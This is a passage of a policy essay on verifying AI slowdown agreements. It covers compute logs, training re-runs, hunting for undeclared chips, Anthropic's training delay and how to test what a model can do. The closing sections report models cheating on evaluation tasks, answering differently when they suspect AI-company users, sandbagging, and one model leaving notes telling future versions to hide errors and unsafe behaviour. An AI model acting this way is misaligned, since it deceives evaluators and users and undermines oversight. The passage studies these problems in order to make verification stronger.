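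Honest mistakes wouldn't produce a training run of this size, because they would be small and spread over thousands of jobs, but a company that cheated could put the whole error into one project. The resulting model would still be small by the company's standards, since all million chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 90 days.

A 6 percent error would therefore be tolerable for a cap on research compute. At worst, the company in the example would have gone from 66 percent to 21 percent instead of 15 percent, which is still a large cut. The same error would make a ban on undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP unenforceable, because such a run could fit within the error.

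How much doubt to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt its government would accept. The treaty the two governments signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

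### Where capabilities research ends

Some of the error comes from disagreement about definitions. Two auditors with the same complete log could put the same job in different categories. Larsen and Dean include misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without intent to deceive.

For example, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) and its pre-training data to improve its models' alignment. Better practice tasks and data also tend to make a model more capable. Larsen and Dean treat improving data as a central case of capabilities research, so Anthropic would have to count this work against its cap unless it could show that the effect on capabilities was minimal.

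Larsen and Dean have a good reason for defining capabilities so broadly. Under a cap, every research team would like its work to count as safety, and a company could describe almost any improvement as making its models more reliable or easier to control. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but think its exact position matters little so long as nobody can classify work that greatly improves capabilities as safety.

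But the definition puts some of the most useful safety research at a disadvantage. A team that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully would compete for the same 15 percent as a team that wants to train a bigger model. The company might then prefer safety projects that don't affect capabilities, even if they do less good. This seems acceptable for a year, especially if other research expands from 4 to 11 percent as in the example, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement.

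*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard cap on all research and development compute as the first of several restrictions. Inspectors would then only need to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. However, the cap would also cover safety research, which a company in a race would probably cut first.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a narrower approach that would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources out of them only after they pass a threshold. Ordinary research could continue, but an inspector would have to find particular activities in the log, which is harder than finding research in general.

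Officials could also judge each project by the danger it poses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this ideal if officials do it well, since companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, but warns that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse such a subjective test. Compute limits are cruder but harder to abuse. Under either approach, the parties could avoid some disputes by having an outside panel classify the largest projects before work on them begins.

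### Re-running parts of the training record

An auditor who only reads a log must trust that the company filled it in honestly. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test training records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters during training, and the developer would keep the code and data it used between snapshots. An inspector could later repeat the next stretch of training from one snapshot and compare the result with the following snapshot. If the developer had lied about the data, the two would normally differ.

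The inspector can check a run by repeating a random sample of its segments. By the formula used for the sampled projects, if 6 percent of the segments in a record are false, a sample of 50 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 percent are false, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes don't grow with the length of the record, so for a run of 100,000 segments, repeating 300 would be only 0.3 percent of the work.

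Even an honest re-run will differ slightly from the original, though, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. The inspector has to allow for these differences, which leaves some room for cheating. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one side takes a 1 percent error in current prototypes to mean that 1 percent of a server's answers could come from an undeclared model. The other side replies that the errors occur token by token, so a whole answer from the wrong model would stand out.

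Re-running a job also can't show whether it was labeled correctly. If a company filtered a dataset and called it safety research, the re-run will confirm the filtering but not whether it was safety research.

To find work that is missing from the log, the inspector has to compare the log with the chips' total capacity. A cluster of 25,000 H100s can provide 8.4 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to 7.9 million, the company has to account for the other 500,000 GPU-hours. Power meters could help establish how busy the chips were, because working chips draw more electricity than idle ones.

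A dishonest company could make its figures add up by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. To catch this, an inspector would need an independent estimate of how much compute each job should take and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the unsolved research problems. Re-running a segment requires the company's code, data and parameters, so they also propose doing it on small clusters that both sides have physically secured.

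### Telling training from inference

Some agreements could work with less detail. Amodo, a British hardware company, is developing verification devices. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims these devices might check. A party might claim that certain chips only run finished models, that the model on them has passed particular tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Checking the first claim requires the least information, because an inspector wouldn't need to know anything about the model.

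Training on thousands of chips tends to produce a recognizable pattern of network traffic and power use. The chips all work on the same step, exchange their corrections to the model and begin the next step together, so traffic comes in regular bursts and power use rises and falls across the cluster. When a model serves customers, smaller groups of chips handle separate requests, and the groups exchange little data.

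Reinforcement learning makes this distinction much less useful. The model attempts a task many times, and a training program then adjusts it to favor the attempts that went well. Producing the attempts is inference, and Larsen and Dean list it as such. An inspector could establish that a building full of chips was only running a finished model and still miss that it was helping to train the next one. An inference-only rule would need to cover where the outputs go as well as what the chips are doing.

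Developers could also split or modify a job so that it no longer resembles the kind a rule covers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a method for detecting this, based on realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. Cloud providers are useful sources of evidence because they keep usage records that the developer doesn't control. For example, Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon and Google, among others, so both companies should know roughly how much of their hardware it used, though not necessarily what for. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might be eager to provide evidence but not impartial. When a developer owns its data centers, no cloud provider keeps independent records of its usage.

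### The six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A trace of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | The data that chips send one another | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
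| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the activity measured | Nobody has built all the necessary analysis tools |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Messages, documents and informants' reports | Third parties find it hard to confirm |

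In their view, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Using several should be much safer if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30 percent of violations independently, a violation has less than a 3 percent chance of escaping all three. If the same corrupt technician maintains the taps, the sensors and the chips, that chance may still be 30 percent.

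Staff interviews and whistleblower programs could begin soon, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Each government could test the equipment for itself by paying people to try to break it before relying on it.

Reports from the chips could in principle be the most precise evidence. Lucid Computing, a startup, is developing software for a protected area of the chip that the owner can't tamper with. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) says the software can confirm whether a particular model is running or whether the chip is training, and gives outsiders only a yes or no. Using such reports between states is difficult because American firms design most of the leading chips. Free Times reports that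 China was already suspicious of Western verification technology and rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

Cameras and inspectors are useful mainly for protecting the other equipment. A camera can record someone rewiring a rack or removing a tap, and an inspector can check that a seal is intact, but neither can detect which program a chip is running. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, data centers that train AI would admit inspectors, publish basic information such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim.

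In 2026, developers of the technical methods were testing them on a small scale. Amodo was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot taps the network and recomputes samples of the work to see whether the outputs match. According to Amodo, Lucid was running a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster. Amodo also reported that a government-funded red team, whose job was to defeat the system, had authority over the site's test plan and published failures as well as successes. The red team's results should be better evidence than a successful demonstration, because a device that works when everyone cooperates may not work against someone trying to cheat. Tests on a few racks can't show how the methods would perform in a data center with 100,000 chips.

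Inspectors could use cryptographic proofs to verify which model produced an answer, but the computation required would limit them to occasional samples. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that such a proof takes about 72 to 94 times the normal compute per chip.

The American government considers verification tools too immature to support a treaty, according to Free Times. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) also finds that they aren't ready to deploy. David isn't an expert, and he recommends starting with Tom Milton's October interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and confirm the closures with inspectors and satellites, and that better tools could later allow the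 centers to reopen. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have likewise argued that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Closing a data center is easy to verify but very costly, which is a good reason to fund research on verification tools before they are needed.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones is a small, concrete case for trying these methods. The wait starts when training ends, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Checking the rule requires an account of the company's compute, not just a record of dates.

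Lifland's explanation is that an auditor would have to establish that no internal job was running the restricted model, separate internal work from customers' work, and make sure that a model on sale to the public wasn't doing research whose results went back to the company. These checks also depend on the log covering every chip.

Larsen and Dean's log would make part of this easy, because the auditor could find every internal job that ran the new model during the two weeks and follow the links to any research jobs it launched. The public report of shares would barely help, because a model can assist researchers without using much of a company's compute. In the example with a million H100-equivalents, the 60,000 that might go missing would almost certainly be enough to run a new model for the whole research staff.

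The log wouldn't determine when the 14 days begin. Developers train a model in stages and save snapshots as they go, and a late snapshot may be nearly as useful as the finished model. If researchers had already used one for a month before the company declared the training complete, the waiting period would accomplish little. An enforceable rule would have to cover snapshots or start the 14 days at a stage of training that an auditor can identify in the record.

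Because safety work is exempt, the dispute over categories arises again. Suppose the new model spends its first two weeks writing practice tasks that teach honesty, and Anthropic then uses them to train the model's successor. Anthropic could reasonably call this alignment research. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, it would count as capabilities research if the tasks also made the successor more capable, and people might not know whether they did until after the two weeks.

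Anthropic also has to decide which models "advance the frontier". It might train a smaller model on a new model's outputs and treat the smaller one as exempt, even though it had gained much of the new model's ability. An auditor could detect this from the log, which records when a model's outputs are used for training, but whether it was allowed would depend on the rule.

For now, Anthropic would gain little by cheating. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Researchers could still use the previous model during the two-week waiting period, so they would keep most of that help. A violation would gain them only two weeks of the new model's additional help. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would make cheating more tempting and give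 an auditor four to six times as many days of logs to check.

METR is well placed to do the checking, since Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. METR would need to see individual jobs, including the research code that Anthropic most wants to protect. thezvi complains that the embedded evaluators haven't received that kind of access.

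## Finding compute that was not declared

An auditor who reads every log in a company's declared data centers learns nothing about chips the company keeps elsewhere. Finding those chips is probably the weakest part of verification.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: monitoring chips already under control, making sure newly made chips come under control, and finding existing chips that were never declared. It argues that the search for undeclared chips is the first of these to fail as agreements try to cover smaller training runs, because small sites leave few traces.

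*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and aerial images, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three require the country to admit inspectors to its data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their own location or use. Most of these methods detect something a training run needs, such as chips, a building, electricity, money or people, and a bigger run needs more of each.

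### How much power a training run draws

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips that a run needs:

n = C / (p × u × t)

An H100 at 40 percent of its peak performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 90 days last 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days therefore needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

Each H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so the whole run draws about 45 MW. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. The lowest is the threshold above which a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban runs.

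| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Would the site stand out in satellite images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes, unless someone hides it |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes, and it would be hard to hide |

The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Whether outsiders can enforce a threshold therefore depends largely on how high it is set.

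A violator could draw less power by using fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that stayed below 10 MW would use about 7,000 H100s and take 13 months instead of three. More efficient chips would also reduce the power needed, and doubling the work done per watt would cut the 90-day run to about 22 MW.

MIRI's draft would put even small clusters under monitoring, starting at about 16 H100s, rather than depend on spotting a half-megawatt building from space. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would gain little by staying below the monitoring line. But somebody would still have to find any cluster of a few hundred chips that its owner had not declared.

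### Counting chips as they are made and sold

Counting chips at the factory is easier than looking for them afterward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers. The chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to be covert.

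The accounting is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips acquired − chips scrapped or resold − chips declared

Suppose a country has acquired 2 million chips. It declares 1.8 million and says that another 150,000 have broken or gone abroad. The remaining 50,000 would be more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But if the purchase records are uncertain by 5 percent, the total could be off by 100,000 chips, and the missing 50,000 may not exist. The country could also exaggerate how many chips broke, so an agreement should require owners to hand in broken chips, not just report them.

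Public records already show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Many of those owners could probably be identified with more work, but it's possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

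Governments can track chip shipments through customs data. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import many more chips than their declared data centers need. They cite the US Blue Lantern program, in which officials check arms exports before and after shipment. Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, as China does. Inspectors would have to count those at the factory, with China's permission.

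Chips could also report where they are. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key that identifies a chip could fake the chip's location. Older chips would need an additional processor to support this check.

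### Buildings and heat

Epoch AI also looks for the data centers themselves. It estimated the compute capacity of one Meta site from land-use maps, gas turbine permits, and satellite and aerial images of the cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The site combines weatherproof tents with rented space and Meta's usual buildings, so the outline of a single building would have been a poor basis for the estimate.

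By the time Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had found facilities holding about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. That share is modest, but Epoch was looking only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. An intelligence agency could search harder and use sources Epoch doesn't have.

Cooling is the best clue in a satellite image. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square meters, but it has cooling towers or water chillers normally seen on much larger buildings. A data center with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. The evidence for the 10 MW detection threshold comes mainly from one open-source classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below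 it. With only four sites below 10 MW, the true threshold could easily be lower.

A data center's waste heat is harder to hide than its appearance. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason, though they acknowledge that an owner could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. An infrared image also can't show what produced the heat, which could come from training a model, serving customers or mining cryptocurrency.

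### Electricity records

Electricity use can help analysts recognize a data center and estimate how much computing it does. A data center draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while an office uses less at night. If analysts know the chips' efficiency, they can convert the energy used into a rough number of FLOP. They can get the electricity figures from a cooperative utility, from meters on the grid or by spying.

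However, many other customers have a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves some out. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. A team could plausibly check all of these one at a time. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about that much.

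Grid records also miss a data center that generates its own power. A 45 MW site that does this leaves other evidence, since gas turbines need fuel and usually permits. But a half-megawatt site needs only a generator of the size many hospitals keep for emergencies.

### Money, staff and informants

An H100 costs $25,000 or more, so 32,000 of them cost at least $800 million, not counting the building and electricity. Banks could flag purchases of that size, just as they already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, although shell companies can disguise the buyer. The 320 chips needed for a run at MIRI's ban threshold would cost about $8 million, which wouldn't look unusual for a university or a mid-sized company.

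Several proposals also include monitoring where AI researchers work. If a dozen specialists in large training runs left their jobs with no obvious new employer, an intelligence agency would want to know why. But a government could keep such specialists in their declared jobs and have them work on the secret project part of the time.

An informant can reveal what a building is for, which neither images nor power records can show. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three whistleblowers who reported it later shared $83 million.

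Informants are more likely to expose large projects because more people know about them. If each of 200 insiders has an independent 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, compared with 26 percent for 30 insiders. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the others. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that staff wouldn't have to find a safe way to contact them.

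### Inspecting a suspect site

None of these signs proves a violation, so inspectors eventually have to look inside. They can count the chips in a building and compare the count with the declaration. This works well for a data center, because nobody can quickly remove 30,000 chips and the cooling equipment without leaving traces. It works less well for a container of 100 chips, which someone could move before inspectors arrived.

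False alarms limit how much inspections can do. If analysts screen 20,000 small data centers and wrongly flag 1 percent of them, they will want to visit 200 innocent sites. A threshold that requires hundreds of visits to private buildings would be much harder to negotiate than the handful of yearly inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union argued over in 1963.

The inspected party can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, or as grounds to presume that the party is hiding something. That makes sense if the other side has to present evidence before it demands a visit. Without that requirement, a government could use inspections to look around its rival's military bases and treat every refusal as proof of cheating.

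### Training spread over many sites

A cheat could split a training run between several buildings to keep each one small. Ordinarily, the chips in a run exchange corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In an early public demonstration in 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. It reported that the chips stayed busy 83 to 96 percent of the time. But the run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so it is weak evidence about how much efficiency a run a thousand times larger would lose.

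Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. If splitting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP wasted a fifth of the work, the run would need 40,000 H100s instead of 32,000. At 5,000 per site, they would fill eight sites drawing 7 MW each, and a satellite search with a 10 MW detection limit could miss them all. One big site is simpler and cheaper, so nobody would split a legal run this way, but a ban would give cheats a reason to do so.

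Some methods can still detect a run that is split across sites. To split it, the cheat has to buy 8,000 more chips, staff eight sites and send data between them. The supplier's records show 40,000 missing chips whether they are in one building or eight, which is a strong argument for Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Records of ownership can also attribute compute to the wrong country. For example, a Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia, which American export rules generally permit if the customer and the use aren't restricted. The chips then count toward Malaysia's total, and China can truthfully declare every chip on its territory without including the rented ones. An agreement would have to require each party to report the compute it rents as well as the compute it owns. The cloud provider could report the same rental separately so that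 inspectors could compare the two figures.

Smuggled chips are a more serious problem because the records themselves are wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

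Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the diverted chips reported in indictments and the press, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for false allegations and scaled up for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The two estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. However, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and put it anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, that range would put the total anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

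Chip accounting can reveal that chips are unaccounted for, but it can't show where they went. In one of the largest cases, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that restricted chips were still reaching China by other routes, through university purchases and Southeast Asia.

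Beijing may know where many of these chips are, and could declare them under an agreement. It would be more likely to do so if the agreement promised not to punish the buyers. If it did not declare them, American records would be little help, because they would still list the chips as belonging to a company in another country. However, 660,000 H100s would together draw more than 900 MW, and any large group of them would need a building that satellites could pick out.

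### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Chips that a country already owns when it signs an agreement are the hardest to account for, because nobody tracked them from the factory. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that chips have typically remained in use for training frontier models for about four years, but that figure comes from companies that could buy better ones. A cheating country that couldn't get new chips would probably keep using its old ones until they broke.

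Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the most optimistic estimate. The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the plan think the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly because most are in giant data centers and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

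About 300,000 chips would be 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. If each were as fast as an H100, they could perform nearly 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, almost a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. So the secret project could break the rules within days. The decade is an estimate of how long the project would take to become dangerous, and it depends on the project having far less compute than the declared data centers and learning little from their research. Those conditions may hold under Plan A, which lets declared AI keep advancing until the mid-2030s. The estimate would be much less reassuring under a ban, because the secret project would catch up while the declared projects made no progress.

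Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule one out, and that a site with 10,000 would be easier to hide. They used only public information, so intelligence agencies may already have better information.

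The longer a hidden site exists, the more likely it is to be found, because every year brings new satellite images and another chance for an employee to talk. A site with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year has only about a one-in-three chance of staying secret for ten years. But better algorithms make cheating easier. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that now takes 45 MW to train would take less than 10 MW in a little over two years. An agreement with a fixed threshold would miss it, and if the threshold kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to search for sites small enough to fit in shipping containers.

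### Could an outsider confirm Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, a delay of at least six weeks. No agreement required the delay, but an agreement to slow AI development would depend on many similar claims. This one is especially hard to check because it concerns a training run that didn't happen.

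Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and argues that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. Physical evidence wouldn't help much. Satellite images could show when a data center was finished and roughly how much power it could use. If the only cluster big enough for the run wasn't ready in November, the images might cast doubt on the delay, but an outsider would have to know which cluster Anthropic meant to use.

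Power records would probably show nothing unusual. All of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of compute, so chips that weren't pretraining the new model could serve customers or run experiments, and would use similar amounts of electricity. Purchases would be no more revealing, because companies arrange chips and data center space well ahead and wouldn't cancel them over six weeks. Amazon and Google might be able to say that no very large new training job had started on their chips, but they wouldn't know whether Anthropic had ever planned one for November.

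The best public evidence of the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic said in it that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". This shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for Amodei's essay, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. Even Tech Trenches concludes from the filing that something changed. But the prospectus doesn't establish the dates or how firm the original plan was.

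Only Anthropic's own records could settle those points. An auditor would want the training schedule from before the decision, a record of the chips reserved for November, and the log of every large job until pretraining began. The log would also show what Anthropic did during the six weeks. If it improved its existing models' capabilities, the delay would have slowed it down less than the announcement implies. METR's researchers left on 29 October, before the run was due to start, and the embedded evaluators still lack full access, according to thezvi.

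To help prove future delays, a developer could send an evaluator a cryptographic commitment to its training schedule as soon as the schedule was made, then open the commitment when it claimed to have postponed a run. This would prove the date of the schedule but not that the developer meant to keep to it. A developer that wanted credit for restraint could schedule every run six weeks too early, so the evaluator should also check that the developer had reserved the chips.

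## Checking claims about what a model can do

An auditor with Anthropic's schedules and job logs could establish when the company planned a training run, but nobody can tell from logs what the finished model can do. Somebody has to test the model, and the result depends a good deal on who tests it and how.

A capability claim states that a model can or can't do a certain kind of task under certain conditions. One example is "The model can find an unknown flaw in a web browser within ten hours, using $1,000 of computing." Without the time and cost limits, this claim would be hard to check.

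### What a test can prove

If the model finds a flaw, the evaluator knows that it can. If it doesn't, the evaluator knows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that budget. Write s(e) for the score that a model gets under test method e. What the model can do is the best score that any method would produce:

c = max s(e), taken over all methods e

An evaluator tries only some methods, so the highest genuine score so far is a lower bound on c. Someone with a better prompt or better tools may raise this bound later, but failed attempts cannot lower it.

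Even for a single method, repeated failures don't prove that the model can't succeed. If all n independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95 percent confidence limit). After a hundred failures, the rate could still be 3 percent, and at that rate an attacker who ran the model a thousand times would succeed about 30 times.

Overstatement is easier to expose than understatement. If a developer claims that its model has an ability, a regulator can ask for a demonstration. A developer that truthfully says its model can't help design a pathogen has no similar way to prove it. This undermines the unravelling argument, which assumes that readers can check whatever a developer discloses. A developer with a harmless model can't distinguish itself from one that tested a dangerous model poorly.

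Developers have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, which is the error that testers can catch. A capability threshold of the kind Amodei prefers would give developers a reason to understate their models' abilities.

### Why a compute figure is no substitute

Tests give no upper limit on what a model can do, and a regulator can't reliably infer one from training compute, because a more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. A treaty that ranked models by training FLOP would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

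Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve also differ widely. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 3 at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would then take between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator who wanted to adjust the threshold wouldn't know where in that range to set it.

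Compute at the time of use adds to the gap. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a program can check whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one solution in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

Thirty attempts raise it above 99 percent. The training total excludes this computing, and the user decides how much of it to buy.

Measuring perplexity avoids some of these difficulties, because the model only has to predict a fixed text and the tester has little to elicit. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time. The data will help people follow the trend, but it won't show what a model can do when given tools or thirty attempts.

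### The same model with different scores

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It determines what input the model receives, what actions it can take and how much of its earlier work remains available to it. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text.

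ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other companies' models, which makes sense because the standard harness gives no company an advantage. The higher figure matters more for a safety threshold, since anyone with the same features could get that performance. If an agreement set a limit of 80 percent without naming a harness, OpenAI could truthfully report that Astra was well below the limit by citing the lower figure.

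METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, vary even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

The lowest figure comes from counting cheated runs as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. Neither rule is quite right. A model that gets hold of the answers has shown that it can get around the test, which is worrying but isn't the skill the task was meant to measure. Still, it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Even the lower bound is therefore open to dispute, and the parties to an agreement would have to settle the counting rule before the test, because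 once the results are in, each side will know which rule it prefers.

### When a model performs below its ability

The most common reason a model scores below its actual ability is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators didn't draw out its best performance. Outside evaluators often have days or weeks with a model that the developer's engineers have worked on for months. More time and better tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, so a cautious agreement would add a margin to measured scores. For example, if better methods have typically raised scores on a test by 20 points within a year, a model that scores 65 should count as having reached a threshold of 80.

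Models may also change their answers depending on who they think is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, so evaluators have lost one way of noticing this behavior.

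Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't seem to expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that nobody can anticipate new problems by sampling real use. Both seem right. A sample of ordinary office work would provide little evidence of whether a model could attack a power grid, because hardly anyone asks it to.

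Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to measure. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, or a model could do so without anyone intending it. Some evidence suggests that training can produce concealment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. These findings don't prove that any model has hidden a dangerous ability in a test, but they do mean that evaluators can't assume a model is trying its best.

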